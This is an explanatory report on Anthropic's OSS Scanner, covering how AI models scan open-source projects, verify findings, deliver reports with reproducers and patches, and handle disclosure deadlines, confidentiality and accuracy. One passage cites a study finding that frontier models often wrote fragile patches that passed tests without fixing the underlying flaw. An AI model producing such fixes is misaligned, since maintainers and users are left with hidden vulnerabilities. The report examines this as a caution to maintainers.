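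The entry test does not exclude small teams either. nvm, one of the first nine projects, has long had a single maintainer. A project can therefore get in without a large staff, though one example is little evidence of how many others could manage. The main obstacle for an important small library is the work that follows enrolment.

### The Defender Advantage Fund

Anthropic has also promised help with that work. In August 2026 it committed $35 million in credits for using its models to a Defender Advantage Fund for open-source security. According to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), the grants have three purposes:

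- patching current vulnerabilities in widely used projects
- automating scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy
- developing designs that prevent whole classes of attack.

The money for patches is the most relevant to overstretched maintainers, because so many of the flaws Anthropic has reported remain unfixed. Automation could help more projects in the long run if someone turns the results into tools a small team can use with little setup.

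TNW points out the fund's main limitation, which is that credits don't provide maintainers. They pay for model use, so they mostly help projects that already have people to run the models. KIberblick raises a similar objection to OSS Scanner, but it applies more strongly to the fund, because someone has to plan and supervise work done with credits, while enrolled projects receive scans with little effort. Anthropic's earlier $4 million in donations was a much smaller sum, but an organisation can spend a donation on people's time.

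Blanco wrote that the fund keeps OSS Scanner free. This may be true, but Blanco did not have the text of Anthropic's launch post, and the three purposes TNW lists for the fund do not include paying for the scanner. Anthropic also runs the scans on its own models, so it could offer them free without awarding a grant.

The fund would help a two-person library most if the credits went to an outside group with its own engineers, such as a foundation. The group could use the models to draft patches and test them before sending them to the volunteers. The volunteers would still have to review and release each patch, but they would start from a tested fix instead of an unverified report.

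## How a scan becomes a report

After accepting a project, Anthropic builds the code, uses Claude models to search it for flaws, has AI agents check the findings and emails the results to the maintainers. The curl project, for example, applied at the end of October 2026 and received its first reports early on 5 November (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

### Building and searching the code

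Anthropic builds the project from the Dockerfile that its maintainers supplied when they applied. The scan then runs without internet access, as KIberblick explains, so the models can use only what that file installs. If the Dockerfile builds the project without an optional feature, the models can still read that feature's code but cannot run it, so they will find it harder to confirm a flaw there.

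The models work in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems. They try to break the program, and the sandbox keeps their tests from reaching a real server or revealing an unfixed flaw to outsiders. It also prevents the models from looking up recent bug reports, so unless Anthropic supplies those with the code, the scanner may report a bug someone else reported the week before.

An earlier experiment suggests how the models search. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.6 in a sandbox with Python, fuzzers and debuggers (tools that pause a program and inspect its memory). Without specific instructions, the model found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. With such tools, a model can read a function, identify a possible missing check, write an input that the check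 would have blocked, and run the program to see what happens. If nothing goes wrong, it can adjust the input or drop the idea.

Some findings published on Anthropic's dashboard evidently came from running the code, because their titles are written like a sanitizer's error messages and give the type of memory error and the line where the program stopped.

Anthropic has also published the *defending code reference harness*, an example scanning process for people who want to use Claude on their own code. The user first has Claude write a threat model, then scan the code with that threat model in mind. Claude then verifies the findings, removes duplicates, ranks what is left and drafts fixes. OSS Scanner may differ in the details, but this order makes sense for any scanner of its kind. Starting with a threat model directs the search towards code that attackers can reach, and drafting fixes last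 avoids writing patches for flaws that don't exist.

### Checking by AI agents

AI agents cross-check the findings before Anthropic sends the reports. Claude Security, the company's paid scanner, has a similar step. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* calls it "multi-stage verification" and says that Claude critically reviews its own findings before users see them.

A second check by a model works best on questions it can answer by running the program or reading the code. An agent can rerun a test to see whether the crash happens again, or find a safeguard elsewhere in the code that the first model missed. The check helps much less when the answer isn't in the code. For example, if the first model wrongly treated a file as one that strangers can supply, a second model reading the same code may well do the same. The outside security firms on the human-reviewed route can also make this mistake,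 but they are at least independent of the model that found the flaw.

Anthropic has not published separate figures for OSS Scanner, so outsiders cannot tell how many findings the agents reject. Anthropic also does not seem to have said which model scans a given project, as Stenberg noted. It promises its "strongest models", which could mean several. It is more specific about Claude Security, where Claude Mythos does the scanning and other models handle simple jobs such as listing the files in a folder. If OSS Scanner finds nothing in a project, the maintainers would want to know which model scanned it, because a clean result from Mythos is more reassuring than one from a weaker model.

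### The email

curl's first delivery was an automated email with the subject "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". The attached archive contained a separate text file for each finding, along with the reproducers and, in many cases, proposed patches. The scanner had rated one of the 45 flaws medium and the other 44 low. The archive also described 23 ordinary bugs, which brought the total to 68 findings.

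The scanner tries to separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs before it reports them, so maintainers can start with the suspected vulnerabilities and leave the rest for later. The curl team did this, and by 18 November, nearly two weeks after the email, it had not yet analysed the 23 ordinary bugs.

An archive of text files still takes some work to process. Stenberg used scripts and "lots of manual fiddling" to turn the 45 reports into separate entries in curl's issue tracker, where its developers discuss problems. He spread this over several days so the team would not face them all at once. The maintainers of a one- or two-person project might prefer to wait for a free week before opening the archive, but any serious flaw described in it would then stay unfixed for longer.

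### What a report contains

Each report explains the suspected flaw and includes a reproducer and Claude's severity rating. Where possible, it also identifies the change that introduced the flaw and proposes a patch. Anthropic can record up to three severity ratings for a finding on its dashboard, one each from Claude, the security firm and the maintainer, but an unreviewed report reaches the maintainer with only Claude's.

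#### The reproducer

Each reproducer includes what a maintainer needs to trigger the flaw. Because the maintainers supplied the Dockerfile, they can also rebuild the environment where the model tested the program.

A reproducer makes a report much easier to check, because the maintainer can run a script and watch for the crash instead of tracing the suspected flaw through the code by hand and ruling out every safeguard that might block it. If the script does nothing, the code may still be flawed, but a busy maintainer has good reason to turn to another report first.

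OpenSSL's Anton Arapov told Pogorelec that a report with a real exploit is "basically job done for an engineer". The exploit shows that the flaw exists, but a crash doesn't show whether the flaw matters under the project's threat model. Suppose a reproducer crashes a library every time by passing a negative number as the length of a text. If the library's documentation tells programmers never to pass a negative length, and no outsider can make a program that uses the library do so, the crash is only a bug. Of the 45 vulnerabilities reported to curl, its team judged 36 to be real bugs but not security flaws.

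The maintainer also has to check how the reproducer triggers the flaw. If it calls an internal function directly, it may skip the checks that normally protect that function, and the crash might never occur in real use. Flaws that don't cause a crash require even more judgement. If a script shows that one user can read another user's file, someone who knows the software has to decide whether that is a flaw or a sharing feature.

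#### The bisection

A bisection is a search through past versions of the code for the change that introduced a flaw. The scanner first tests a version halfway through the project's history. If the reproducer works there, the flaw is at least that old, and the scanner next tests a version from the earlier half. If it does not, the scanner tests one from the later half. Each test halves the number of candidate changes, so a search through 1,000 changes takes about 10 tests and one through 30,000 takes about 15.

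Maintainers can use the bisection result to see which releases are affected and which users need to update. Stenberg asked curl's community to help work out exactly when each confirmed vulnerability was introduced, and a reliable bisection would save them much of that work. The change that introduced the vulnerability may also show what its author was trying to do, which helps whoever writes the fix.

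Bisection is not always possible. Old versions may no longer build with current tools, or the reproducer may rely on a feature they lack. In the second case, the search could point to the change that added the feature, even if the faulty code is older.

#### The candidate patch

A proposed patch can save a maintainer time, but it needs as much scrutiny as the report. Anthropic warns in its agreement with projects that patches may be incomplete or may "impair or break functionality", as KIberblick points out. For curl, a few of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but most of the fixes took human effort.

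A patch can stop the reproducer from working without removing the flaw. If a program crashes on a file with an oversized header, a patch that rejects only that header will make the test pass, but a slightly different file may still crash the program.

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found this kind of failure in ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They asked the models to patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities, and varied the instructions. In some runs a model had one attempt, while in others it could try again after feedback from a checking tool or explore freely. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved.

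Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added fragile checks that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause. Some patches also subtly changed what the program did. The researchers concluded that highly automated patching was more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix known ones.

The study did not test OSS Scanner, and its results probably make the average patch look worse than it is, because the researchers chose six difficult flaws and did not use a Mythos model. Many of the flaws OSS Scanner reports are much simpler. Still, the study gives maintainers good reason to work out the cause of a flaw themselves before accepting a patch, and to test the patch on more than the supplied reproducer.

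### What maintainers can tell the scanner

According to Pogorelec, maintainers can tell the scanner which parts of the software to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how serious they consider different flaws and what sort of patches they want.

The developers of a video library, for example, could ask the scanner to skip their demo programs, which nobody uses for real work. They could tell it to treat video files as hostile, because people download them from strangers, but to trust the settings that an app's developer chooses. They might want it to rate a flaw low if it only crashes the video player and high if it lets an attacker run code. They could also ask for small patches that come with a test and require no new libraries.

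The guidance on hostile inputs is probably the most useful of the four, since it's often unclear from the code who controls an input. Claude Security has the same problem. It writes a threat model from a company's code, but Anthropic acknowledges that this can miss how the company actually uses the software, so the company can edit the threat model.

curl might have received fewer false alarms with more guidance. Stenberg doesn't mention giving the scanner any, and his team has been gradually raising its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. If the scanner had applied that higher bar, it might have listed many of the 44 low-rated flaws among the ordinary bugs. The team would still have had to fix them, but with less urgency. Since a project's standards can change in this way, maintainers need to keep the guidance up to date.

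Guidance can also hide real vulnerabilities. If the video library's developers tell the scanner to trust settings, but some websites let visitors choose them, the scanner may dismiss a flaw that those visitors can exploit. When maintainers aren't sure whether to trust an input, it's safer to have the scanner treat it as hostile, even if that produces some extra reports.

### Later scans, feedback and credit

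After the first scan, OSS Scanner rescans a project from time to time for vulnerabilities in new code and any it missed before. Old code is worth searching again because a model doesn't search it the same way every time. Anthropic says this is why two runs of Claude Security on identical code can produce different results, and it very likely applies to OSS Scanner too. Newer models may also find flaws that older ones could not. Maintainers who receive no reports after one scan therefore cannot conclude that their code is free of vulnerabilities.

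Anthropic has not published a timetable. Pogorelec reports that how often it scans a project will depend on demand and how widely people use the software, among other factors. Demand seems to have grown quickly. The service's repository had received 116 pull requests by the day after the launch, and curl's pull request, at the end of October, was number 1,191. That number may overstate how many projects had applied, because GitHub numbers pull requests and issues in one sequence and some applicants may have tried more than once. A less widely used project could wait some time for its second scan.

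Later scans would be more useful if they accounted for maintainers' decisions on earlier reports. In Claude Security, a finding that a user dismisses does not reappear. Without something similar in OSS Scanner, a project might have to reject the same report after every scan. The reasons for a rejection are also useful, because they often contain knowledge about the software that the models lacked.

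curl makes its decisions public. Each report starts with the label ASSESS, and after a discussion the team gives it a severity or changes the label to NONE. Anthropic's dashboard is less suited to recording such decisions. It usually takes the maintainer's severity rating from a published security advisory, and maintainers rarely publish one for something they consider an ordinary bug. If Anthropic relied on advisories alone, it would hear mostly about the reports that maintainers accepted. Projects can help by adding the reasons for their rejections to the guidance they give the scanner.

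Security advisories usually credit whoever found the flaw. Anthropic gives its findings identifiers that begin with "ANT-2026", and curl kept these in its public issues, so anyone can trace those bugs back to the scanner. Credit is harder to settle when several people find the same flaw independently, but Anthropic's ledger provides some evidence. It lists a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details, for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one in the ledger.

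A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the finding by the time the hash appeared in public. The ledger often also lists an earlier date, but that date comes from Anthropic's own records and outsiders cannot verify it.

### How it differs from other ways of finding flaws

OSS Scanner overlaps with fuzzing, Claude Security and Anthropic's human-reviewed route. They differ mainly in who can use them and who checks the findings.

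| | OSS Scanner | Fuzzing with OSS-Fuzz | Claude Security | Human-reviewed route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose code | Established open-source projects that apply | Important open-source projects that join | The customer's own | Open-source projects that Anthropic chooses |
| Method | Claude models read and run the code | A program tries huge numbers of inputs | Claude Mythos analyses the code | Claude models search the code |
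| Check before delivery | AI agents | An actual crash or error | Claude reviews its findings | An outside security firm |
| Later scans | Periodic, with no published timetable | Continuous | As the code changes | Regular |
| Cost to the user | Free | Free | The cost of running the model | Free |

Many fuzzers track which parts of a program each input reaches. When an input reaches a new part, the fuzzer saves it and makes small changes to it to try to get further. This explores a program efficiently, but an input that reaches a faulty line exposes the flaw only if it also contains the right values. That is how automated tools could run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. A model that reads the line can work out which values would trigger the flaw and try them directly.

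Models can also combine flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing to Use AI to Find and Fix Critical* describes how Claude Mythos Preview found several vulnerabilities in Linux and linked them to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. A fuzzer would normally report each crash separately, and a maintainer might underestimate their combined danger.

Fuzzers remain useful because they test inputs far faster and more cheaply than a model can. Projects can use both, and a model can run a fuzzer itself, as Claude Opus 4.6 could in Anthropic's experiment.

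Claude Security is closer to OSS Scanner in method, but it is a product for companies. Customers need an Enterprise plan, pay for model usage and may scan only their own code, including any open-source software in it. A company can therefore scan the copy of a library in its product even if the library's maintainers have never joined OSS Scanner. Claude Security also tracks each finding until someone fixes it and can send new findings to the company's other tools, which would have spared Stenberg much of his manual work.

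The human-reviewed route starts with the same kind of model-generated finding as OSS Scanner. One of six outside firms then reproduces the flaw, rates its severity and writes the report for the maintainer. With OSS Scanner, maintainers reproduce the flaw and rate its severity themselves, and the model writes the report. Stenberg said the report for curl was as long-winded as other AI reports.

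## Deadlines, secrecy and responsibility for reports

Maintainers have no deadline for fixing a flaw they learn about from an unreviewed report. If a human has reviewed the report, Anthropic gives them a disclosure window, which was 90 days when OSS Scanner launched, and may publish the details once it ends. According to KIberblick, an unreviewed report leads to a window only if Anthropic later confirms the finding by hand and tells the maintainers. Maintainers can apparently agree that a flaw is real without opening a window.

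Most unreviewed reports will probably never get a deadline. Many candidates are still waiting for a first review, so Anthropic has little reason to spend reviewers' time on findings that maintainers already have.

### One flaw on both routes

Suppose a Claude model finds a high-severity memory error in an image library on 9 November 2026. The table shows what could happen on each route if the maintainers never fix it.

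| Date | Human-reviewed route | OSS Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2026 | The finding waits for a review | The maintainers receive an unreviewed report |
| 1 December 2026 | The maintainers receive a confirmed report, and 90 days begin | No deadline |
| 8 February 2027 | 21 days left | 90 days have passed since the email, with no consequence |
| 1 March 2027 | Anthropic may publish the details | Anthropic confirms the flaw and tells the maintainers, and 90 days begin |
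| 30 May 2027 | | Anthropic may publish the details |

OSS Scanner gives these maintainers a three-week head start, which could be much longer in practice because confirmed findings often wait months before Anthropic reports them. But if the maintainers don't use it, the flaw can stay secret and unfixed for 201 days after the first email. Without the later confirmation, it could stay that way indefinitely.

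Anthropic will introduce shorter windows on 1 January 2027, so a high-severity flaw reported on 4 January could become public on 3 February, 26 days before the one reported on 1 December. In the revised policy, Anthropic applies the new windows to vulnerabilities reported from 1 January onwards but does not mention OSS Scanner. The maintainers in the example first heard of the flaw in November and learned in March that it was real. They have until 30 May if the November email counts as the report, but only until 31 March if the March message does.

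Under the new policy, Anthropic may extend a window by 14 days if the maintainers are making progress and ask for more time. If attackers are already using the flaw, it aims to publish after seven days but may extend that by another seven. When maintainers disagree with Anthropic about severity, it generally accepts their rating, so a flaw they consider medium would normally get 45 days instead of 30. If maintainers don't respond within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator, and it will publish when the window ends.

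### Can a real flaw get lost?

KIberblick objects that without a deadline, a real flaw can get lost among other reports without anyone following up. The maintainers and Anthropic both have the report, but the software's users don't know about the danger.

Stenberg thinks someone else would probably have found curl's 45 flaws if the project hadn't joined OSS Scanner, since many people now have capable models and the tools to run them. If an attacker finds a flaw this way, secrecy no longer protects users. If another researcher finds it, they might report it with a deadline, and the maintainers would have to hurry after all.

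KIberblick nevertheless accepts that a 90-day deadline on unchecked findings would be unfair. When a security firm has reproduced a flaw, the maintainers can spend most of the window fixing it. With an unreviewed report, they would first have to spend some of it checking whether there was anything to fix. The burden would grow quickly if many reports arrived at once. If Anthropic had applied its new 45-day window to the 45 flaws it reported to curl, the team would have had to deal with one a day.

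Anthropic could also do harm by publishing a claim it had not checked. A false claim would alarm users and might lead the maintainers to make an unnecessary change, while a true one would help attackers before a fix existed.

These are good reasons not to threaten publication, but they don't justify never following up. Anthropic could send a reminder without setting a deadline. It could also rerun each reproducer on the latest version of the code and tell the maintainers which ones still work, since it already has the reproducers and the build instructions. This would draw attention to the reports most likely to matter and add little work for anyone. It would miss some flaws that are hard to demonstrate, and users would still be unaware of the flaws, but serious reports would be less likely to be overlooked.

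### The public ledger

Until Anthropic publishes a finding's details, its public ledger identifies the finding only by a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the text. Changing even one letter of the text changes the hash, so Anthropic cannot alter its record unnoticed.

The process has four steps:

1. Anthropic puts the finding's details into a file with a fixed format, because even a stray space would change the hash. The details include the project, the location and description of the flaw, the instructions for reproducing it, and the severity ratings so far.
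2. It runs the file through SHA-3-512, a standard hash function, which turns a text of any length into 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters.
3. It puts the hash in the ledger while keeping the file secret.
4. When the disclosure window closes, it normally publishes the file so that outsiders can check it against the hash.

Before Anthropic notifies the maintainers, a dashboard entry shows only the hash and a date. After the report goes out, the entry also shows the severity ratings and the date of discovery. The project's name and the type of flaw stay hidden until the window closes, according to Anthropic's guide to the dashboard. If a security firm later revises its rating, Anthropic shows the new one next to the original, so early misjudgements stay visible.

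The ledger is much less useful for counting mistakes. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, but it can mark an entry as withdrawn. If it does so before publishing the details, outsiders can see that a finding was withdrawn but not what the reported problem was. A false alarm that a maintainer rejects could therefore leave only a struck-through hash.

#### Do unreviewed reports enter it?

Findings that Anthropic sends to maintainers without outside review almost certainly enter the ledger. When Anthropic explained the November recount, it wrote that it had marked many reported findings as duplicates in the ledger, and most of the reports it stopped counting were unreviewed. The ledger's size is also consistent with this. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. The remaining 5,276 are slightly more than the 5,087 findings Anthropic had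 reported with or without outside review.

Anthropic's ledger probably includes OSS Scanner's findings too, since they are also reported findings. The reports to curl have the same kind of "ANT-2026" identifier as the published entries. But Anthropic does not mention OSS Scanner when it explains the ledger, and it may use one numbering system for all its findings. The reports reached curl three days after the November update, so that update cannot show whether Anthropic listed them as reported.

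If these findings are in the ledger, the details of many may stay secret, because Anthropic reveals them when the disclosure window closes, and an unreviewed report has no window unless Anthropic later confirms the finding. A patch or published advisory may also end the secrecy, but Anthropic does not explain how the rule works for reports without a deadline. The ledger therefore does little to answer KIberblick's objection. Outsiders may be able to see that a high-severity report is six months old, but they cannot tell which project received it.

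### What the service agreement means for a volunteer

Projects that join OSS Scanner accept a service agreement. KIberblick examined the agreement in the service's first days and concluded that all the risk lies with the project.

#### Checking reports and patches

Under the agreement, maintainers are responsible for checking every report and proposed patch before they change anything. A volunteer who accepts a patch that stops a crash but corrupts some users' files cannot blame Anthropic for the lack of a review. KIberblick complains that volunteers are doing quality control on a model's output when its own maker cannot keep up with the checking.

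KIberblick describes the duty as applying when maintainers change their code, so a volunteer who never opens a report does not seem to break the agreement. Volunteers generally don't owe their users a fix either, because open-source licences typically provide the software "as is". Bressers (2026) reminds maintainers who feel obliged to meet every demand about these terms in *Dear Open Source Developers*. If a company insists on an immediate repair, he suggests asking it for a job or a donation.

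#### Liability

Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a report, and it limits its total liability to $1,000. A volunteer who spent 40 hours disproving false reports would have done $2,000 of work at $50 an hour, but would probably recover nothing. The cap might matter for other claims, for example if Anthropic accidentally leaked a report about an unfixed flaw.

Low liability limits are common for free services, and most volunteers would not sue over a bad bug report. The clause matters more to a foundation or company that maintains software for paying customers, because a faulty patch could cost it far more than $1,000. Such an organisation can ask a lawyer to read the agreement. Many small projects are not legal entities, so it is unclear whom the agreement binds besides the maintainer who signed up.

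#### Use of data for training

The Register, a technology news site, noted on 9 October that Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to train its models on inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover Claude.ai, Claude Pro and other products for individuals. When Anthropic changed these terms in 2025, it let users choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. It is unclear whether that choice covers OSS Scanner, where maintainers sign up through GitHub and receive reports by email.

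A project's code is already public, so the more sensitive material is what maintainers write privately to Anthropic, such as guidance about hostile inputs or an explanation of why a report is wrong. Anthropic's general notice on model training lists inputs and outputs that users submit as feedback among its possible sources of training data. If Anthropic treats feedback on OSS Scanner reports the same way, a volunteer maintainer's corrections could help train later models.

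Some volunteers will welcome a model that learns from their corrections, since it may send them fewer false alarms. Others may not want to improve a company's product without pay, especially when they already check its reports for free. Volunteers who give feedback should leave other people's confidential reports out of it.

#### Confidentiality

The reports are Anthropic's confidential material, and maintainers must keep them secret until they have fixed the flaw. The secrecy protects users but makes the fix harder to write. Bressers explains that developers working on a secret fix cannot put it in the project's public repository, run their usual automated tests there or ask the wider community to review it. They also have to keep track of who knows about which flaw. Large companies with whole teams for this work still make mistakes.

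Keeping one serious flaw secret is a reasonable burden for a volunteer, but keeping dozens of minor flaws secret may take more effort than fixing them. Secrecy would also prevent a two-person project from posting a confusing report publicly to ask whether anyone understood it.

It is also unclear when secrecy ends for a mistaken report. Read literally, KIberblick's summary would bar maintainers from ever discussing the report in public, because they cannot fix a flaw that does not exist. The same problem arises when maintainers decide not to fix a real bug. Anthropic probably does not want to keep such reports secret forever, but a cautious volunteer would want a written exception.

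### How curl could publish its reports

curl's handling of its reports seems to conflict with the confidentiality clause. On 20 October, shortly before it applied to join OSS Scanner, the project announced that it would handle minor vulnerabilities in public. People who find a flaw of low or medium severity should now report it in curl's public issue tracker. Stenberg followed this policy when he filed all 45 OSS Scanner reports there. On 18 November, 11 of the reported bugs were still unfixed, although anyone could read about them.

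Anthropic may have given curl permission, since the new policy was already public when Anthropic accepted the project. The agreement may contain an exception that KIberblick did not mention, or Anthropic may have changed the agreement after KIberblick's article appeared on 10 October. curl may also have broken the clause without Anthropic objecting. Stenberg's account does not mention confidentiality, so it is unclear which of these happened.

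Publishing the reports helps curl get help from outsiders, whom Stenberg invites to comment on them, propose fixes and review other people's changes. It also addresses KIberblick's worry about forgotten flaws, because any curl user can see which reports are still open and ask about them. Bressers wants other projects to adopt similar policies. He predicts, though he calls this speculation, that companies that need to pass security audits will press maintainers to fix publicly known flaws, even when the actual risk is small.

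Such a policy is safe only if someone can recognise a serious flaw before publishing it. All 45 of curl's flaws qualified for public handling because the scanner had rated none of them above medium. If it had mistakenly rated a critical flaw low, a maintainer who relied on that rating would have given attackers a working reproducer. Maintainers who want to follow curl's example should first check the severity of each report privately and ask Anthropic whether the agreement allows them to publish it.

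## How accurate the reports are

Anthropic expects more than 90% of OSS Scanner's findings to be correct, according to KIberblick, which traces the figure to the company's announcement of the Cyber Mission. How useful that is to a maintainer depends on what "correct" means, because a report can be right or wrong in four ways:

- whether the flaw is real, so that the code misbehaves as the report describes
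- whether it is new, or the project has already fixed it or heard about it from someone else
- whether it is a vulnerability under the project's threat model or just an ordinary bug
- whether the severity rating is about right.

A crash that only an app's own developer can cause may be a real, new bug but not a vulnerability, and rating it high severity would be badly wrong.

Most of Anthropic's figures come from outside testers. These testers can run a reproducer and search public records for earlier reports, but they know less than the maintainers about who can reach the faulty code. The figures are therefore more reliable on whether a flaw exists than on how much it matters.

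### Anthropic's check before the launch

In its launch post, Anthropic described a check of an early version of the scanner. Penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in software by attacking it, examined 97 findings rated high or critical in severity, from 48 projects. The counts below are Pogorelec's, and the intervals are calculated from them.

| Verdict | Findings | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
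| Met Anthropic's standard for disclosure | 85 | 87.6% | 80–93% |
| Real, but a duplicate | 11 | 11.3% | 6–19% |
| Invalid | 1 | 1.0% | 0.2–5.6% |

The intervals show how far chance alone could have shifted each share. They use Wilson's method, which works well with small counts. One finding in 97 was invalid, but the scanner's long-run rate of invalid findings could plausibly be as high as one in 18.

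The real uncertainty is larger, because these intervals treat the 97 findings as independent. The findings came from 48 projects, about two per project. The scanner may repeat the same mistake about how a project works in every report on that project, so a second finding from the same project adds less information than one from a new project.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. *m* is the number of findings per project, and *ρ* measures how strongly verdicts within a project agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (completely). If *m* is about 2 and *ρ* is 0.5, the 97 findings are equivalent to about 64 independent ones. If *ρ* is 1, they are equivalent to only 48, the interval for meeting the standard widens to 75–94%, and the invalid share could be as high as 9%.

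#### Duplicates

Including the 11 duplicates, 96 of the 97 findings (99%) described real flaws. Some duplicates repeated known issues, and others repeated other findings from the scanner.

Duplicates are probably more common in everyday use than in this check. The testers had only about two findings per project, so they had few chances to see the same bug twice, whereas a maintainer may receive dozens of reports at once. When Anthropic recounted its reports in November, the number it had sent directly to maintainers fell by a third, mainly because of duplicates. In the 6 October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) gave another reason to expect duplicates: more than one person runs the same tools.

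#### What the check left out

KIberblick points out that the check did not cover medium- and low-severity findings, which cause much of the tedious triage work. In May, Claude Mythos Preview had rated nearly three-quarters of its candidates medium or low.

A little evidence suggests that lower-rated findings are real about as often as severe ones. By May, reviewers had assessed about 150 lower-rated candidates and confirmed roughly 140. But that is a tiny sample, and the reviewers may have picked the most convincing candidates. A real flaw with a low rating is also more likely than a severe one to be an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability, since it is closer to the line between the two.

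The testers work for Anthropic and normally review its disclosures. This gives them some reason to please the company, but Anthropic's reviewers have rejected hundreds of its other findings, so they don't approve everything. A bigger limitation is that the testers are not the maintainers. When a tester judged that a finding met the disclosure standard, the project's maintainers might still have disagreed.

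The check also covered an early version of the scanner. Anthropic has probably improved it since, but the results cannot show by how much.

### What the dashboard's 94.2% means

The true-positive rate of 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard is the share of reviewed findings that outside firms confirmed as real, including duplicates and bugs that the maintainers won't fix.

By the dashboard's definition, OSS Scanner scored 99% in the pre-launch check, compared with 94.2% for Anthropic's wider programme. The check's 87.6% uses a different definition, so it is not evidence that the scanner is less accurate. The firms rejected 5.8% of the findings they reviewed for the dashboard. At that rate, about five or six of the 97 findings in the check would have been invalid, and the chance of one or none would have been only about 2% if the findings were independent.

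The scanner's AI agents may explain much of the difference, because they screen findings before Anthropic sends them, whereas the dashboard's candidates are unfiltered. A better model could also have helped. Either way, the check suggests that invented flaws are now a fairly small problem, at least among reports with high ratings.

Anthropic's 90% expectation is harder to interpret because KIberblick describes it only as a hit rate. The early version was well above 90% if duplicates count as hits, but slightly below it if every hit must meet the disclosure standard. Even for the lower figure, 90% is well within the interval.

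The dashboard's definition works reasonably well for testing whether models report flaws that don't exist, although Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may confirm or reject a finding by mistake. But it doesn't reliably predict how many vulnerabilities a project will fix. A project could agree that 94 of 100 reports describe real bugs and still find that most of those bugs were already known or outside its threat model.

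VulnCheck questioned the true-positive rate in September, when it was 91.4%, because Anthropic's ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. In November, VulnCheck found it odd that the rate had risen while the number of duplicates rose sharply. But a duplicate of a real bug counts as a true positive, so finding more of them does not lower the rate. The rate also covers only reviewed findings, and the November recount mainly affected unreviewed ones.

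VulnCheck is right to be suspicious of the increase, though. New reviews since August could have raised the rate to 93.2% at most. The remaining percentage point must have come from the changes to earlier reviews, so better models can't explain the whole rise.

### What early users reported

Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, gave the most detailed account. He said that the project had received 74 reports, of which 72 (97%) were valid and five (7%) became CVEs.

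The other 67 valid reports may still have been important. Ordinary bugs don't normally get a CVE number, however accurately a report describes them. Some reports may have been duplicates, and others may have described vulnerabilities in code that wolfSSL had not yet released, so users would not need a public warning. CVE numbers also don't match flaws one to one. Anthropic's dashboard lists two for a single wolfSSL flaw, CVE-2026-5295 and CVE-2026-6678.

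The 74 reports may therefore have included more than five vulnerabilities, but Ouska's figures don't support counting all 72 "valid" reports as vulnerabilities. "Valid" seems to mean that the report described something real in the code.

Reading 74 reports to find five CVEs may still be worthwhile, because flaws in a cryptography library can be very serious. wolfSSL says a separate, earlier batch of findings from Mythos Preview led to eight CVEs. One wolfSSL flaw that the model found would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website, making a fake site look genuine. By its own count, wolfSSL takes 36 hours on average to go from report to fix. A volunteer project with the same mix of reports would need much longer to find the few that mattered most.

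OpenSSL's Anton Arapov rated Anthropic's reports as highly as reports from people, but did not say how many were wrong. Anthropic also quoted Noah Misch of the PostgreSQL database and Stenberg, who wrote that the scanner had found "one of the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years". According to the dashboard, Anthropic's wider programme has also found a critical memory error in OpenSSL and a high-severity flaw in PostgreSQL that let someone send the server into endless recursion without logging in.

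These maintainers are credible because they know their code well and have little reason to overpraise the scanner. But Anthropic chose whom to quote, and it was unlikely to choose a maintainer who had spent a week on false alarms. All four projects also have experienced security teams and heavily tested code, so the scanner could be more or less accurate on other projects. Less-tested code probably has more real flaws to find, but its threat model may not be written down.

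Anthropic reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with Mythos Preview, and that Cloudflare's team considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic gives no figure for that comparison. Cloudflare's engineers were checking their own code, so they could judge the threat model as well as the bugs.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent audit of OSS Scanner. VulnCheck's November criticism draws on Anthropic's public ledger and curl's public issues, and includes no new testing of the findings. The best outside evidence so far comes from curl's team, which published a verdict on each of the 45 reports it received and confirmed five as vulnerabilities.

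### Inflated severity and misread threat models

Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers have complained about inflated severity ratings and that the scanner has gotten some projects' threat models wrong. As KIberblick notes, Anthropic also warns in its agreement with projects that a reported vulnerability may not be real.

Anthropic's May update gives an idea of the scale of the severity problem. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical:

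| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

Of every ten reports the model marked high or critical, a maintainer could expect about six to be rated correctly, three to describe real but less severe flaws, and one to describe a flaw that doesn't exist.

These figures predate OSS Scanner, which may rate the severity of flaws more accurately. The pre-launch check doesn't show whether it does, because Anthropic also discloses medium- and low-severity flaws. Some of the 85 findings could therefore have met its disclosure standard without deserving their high or critical ratings.

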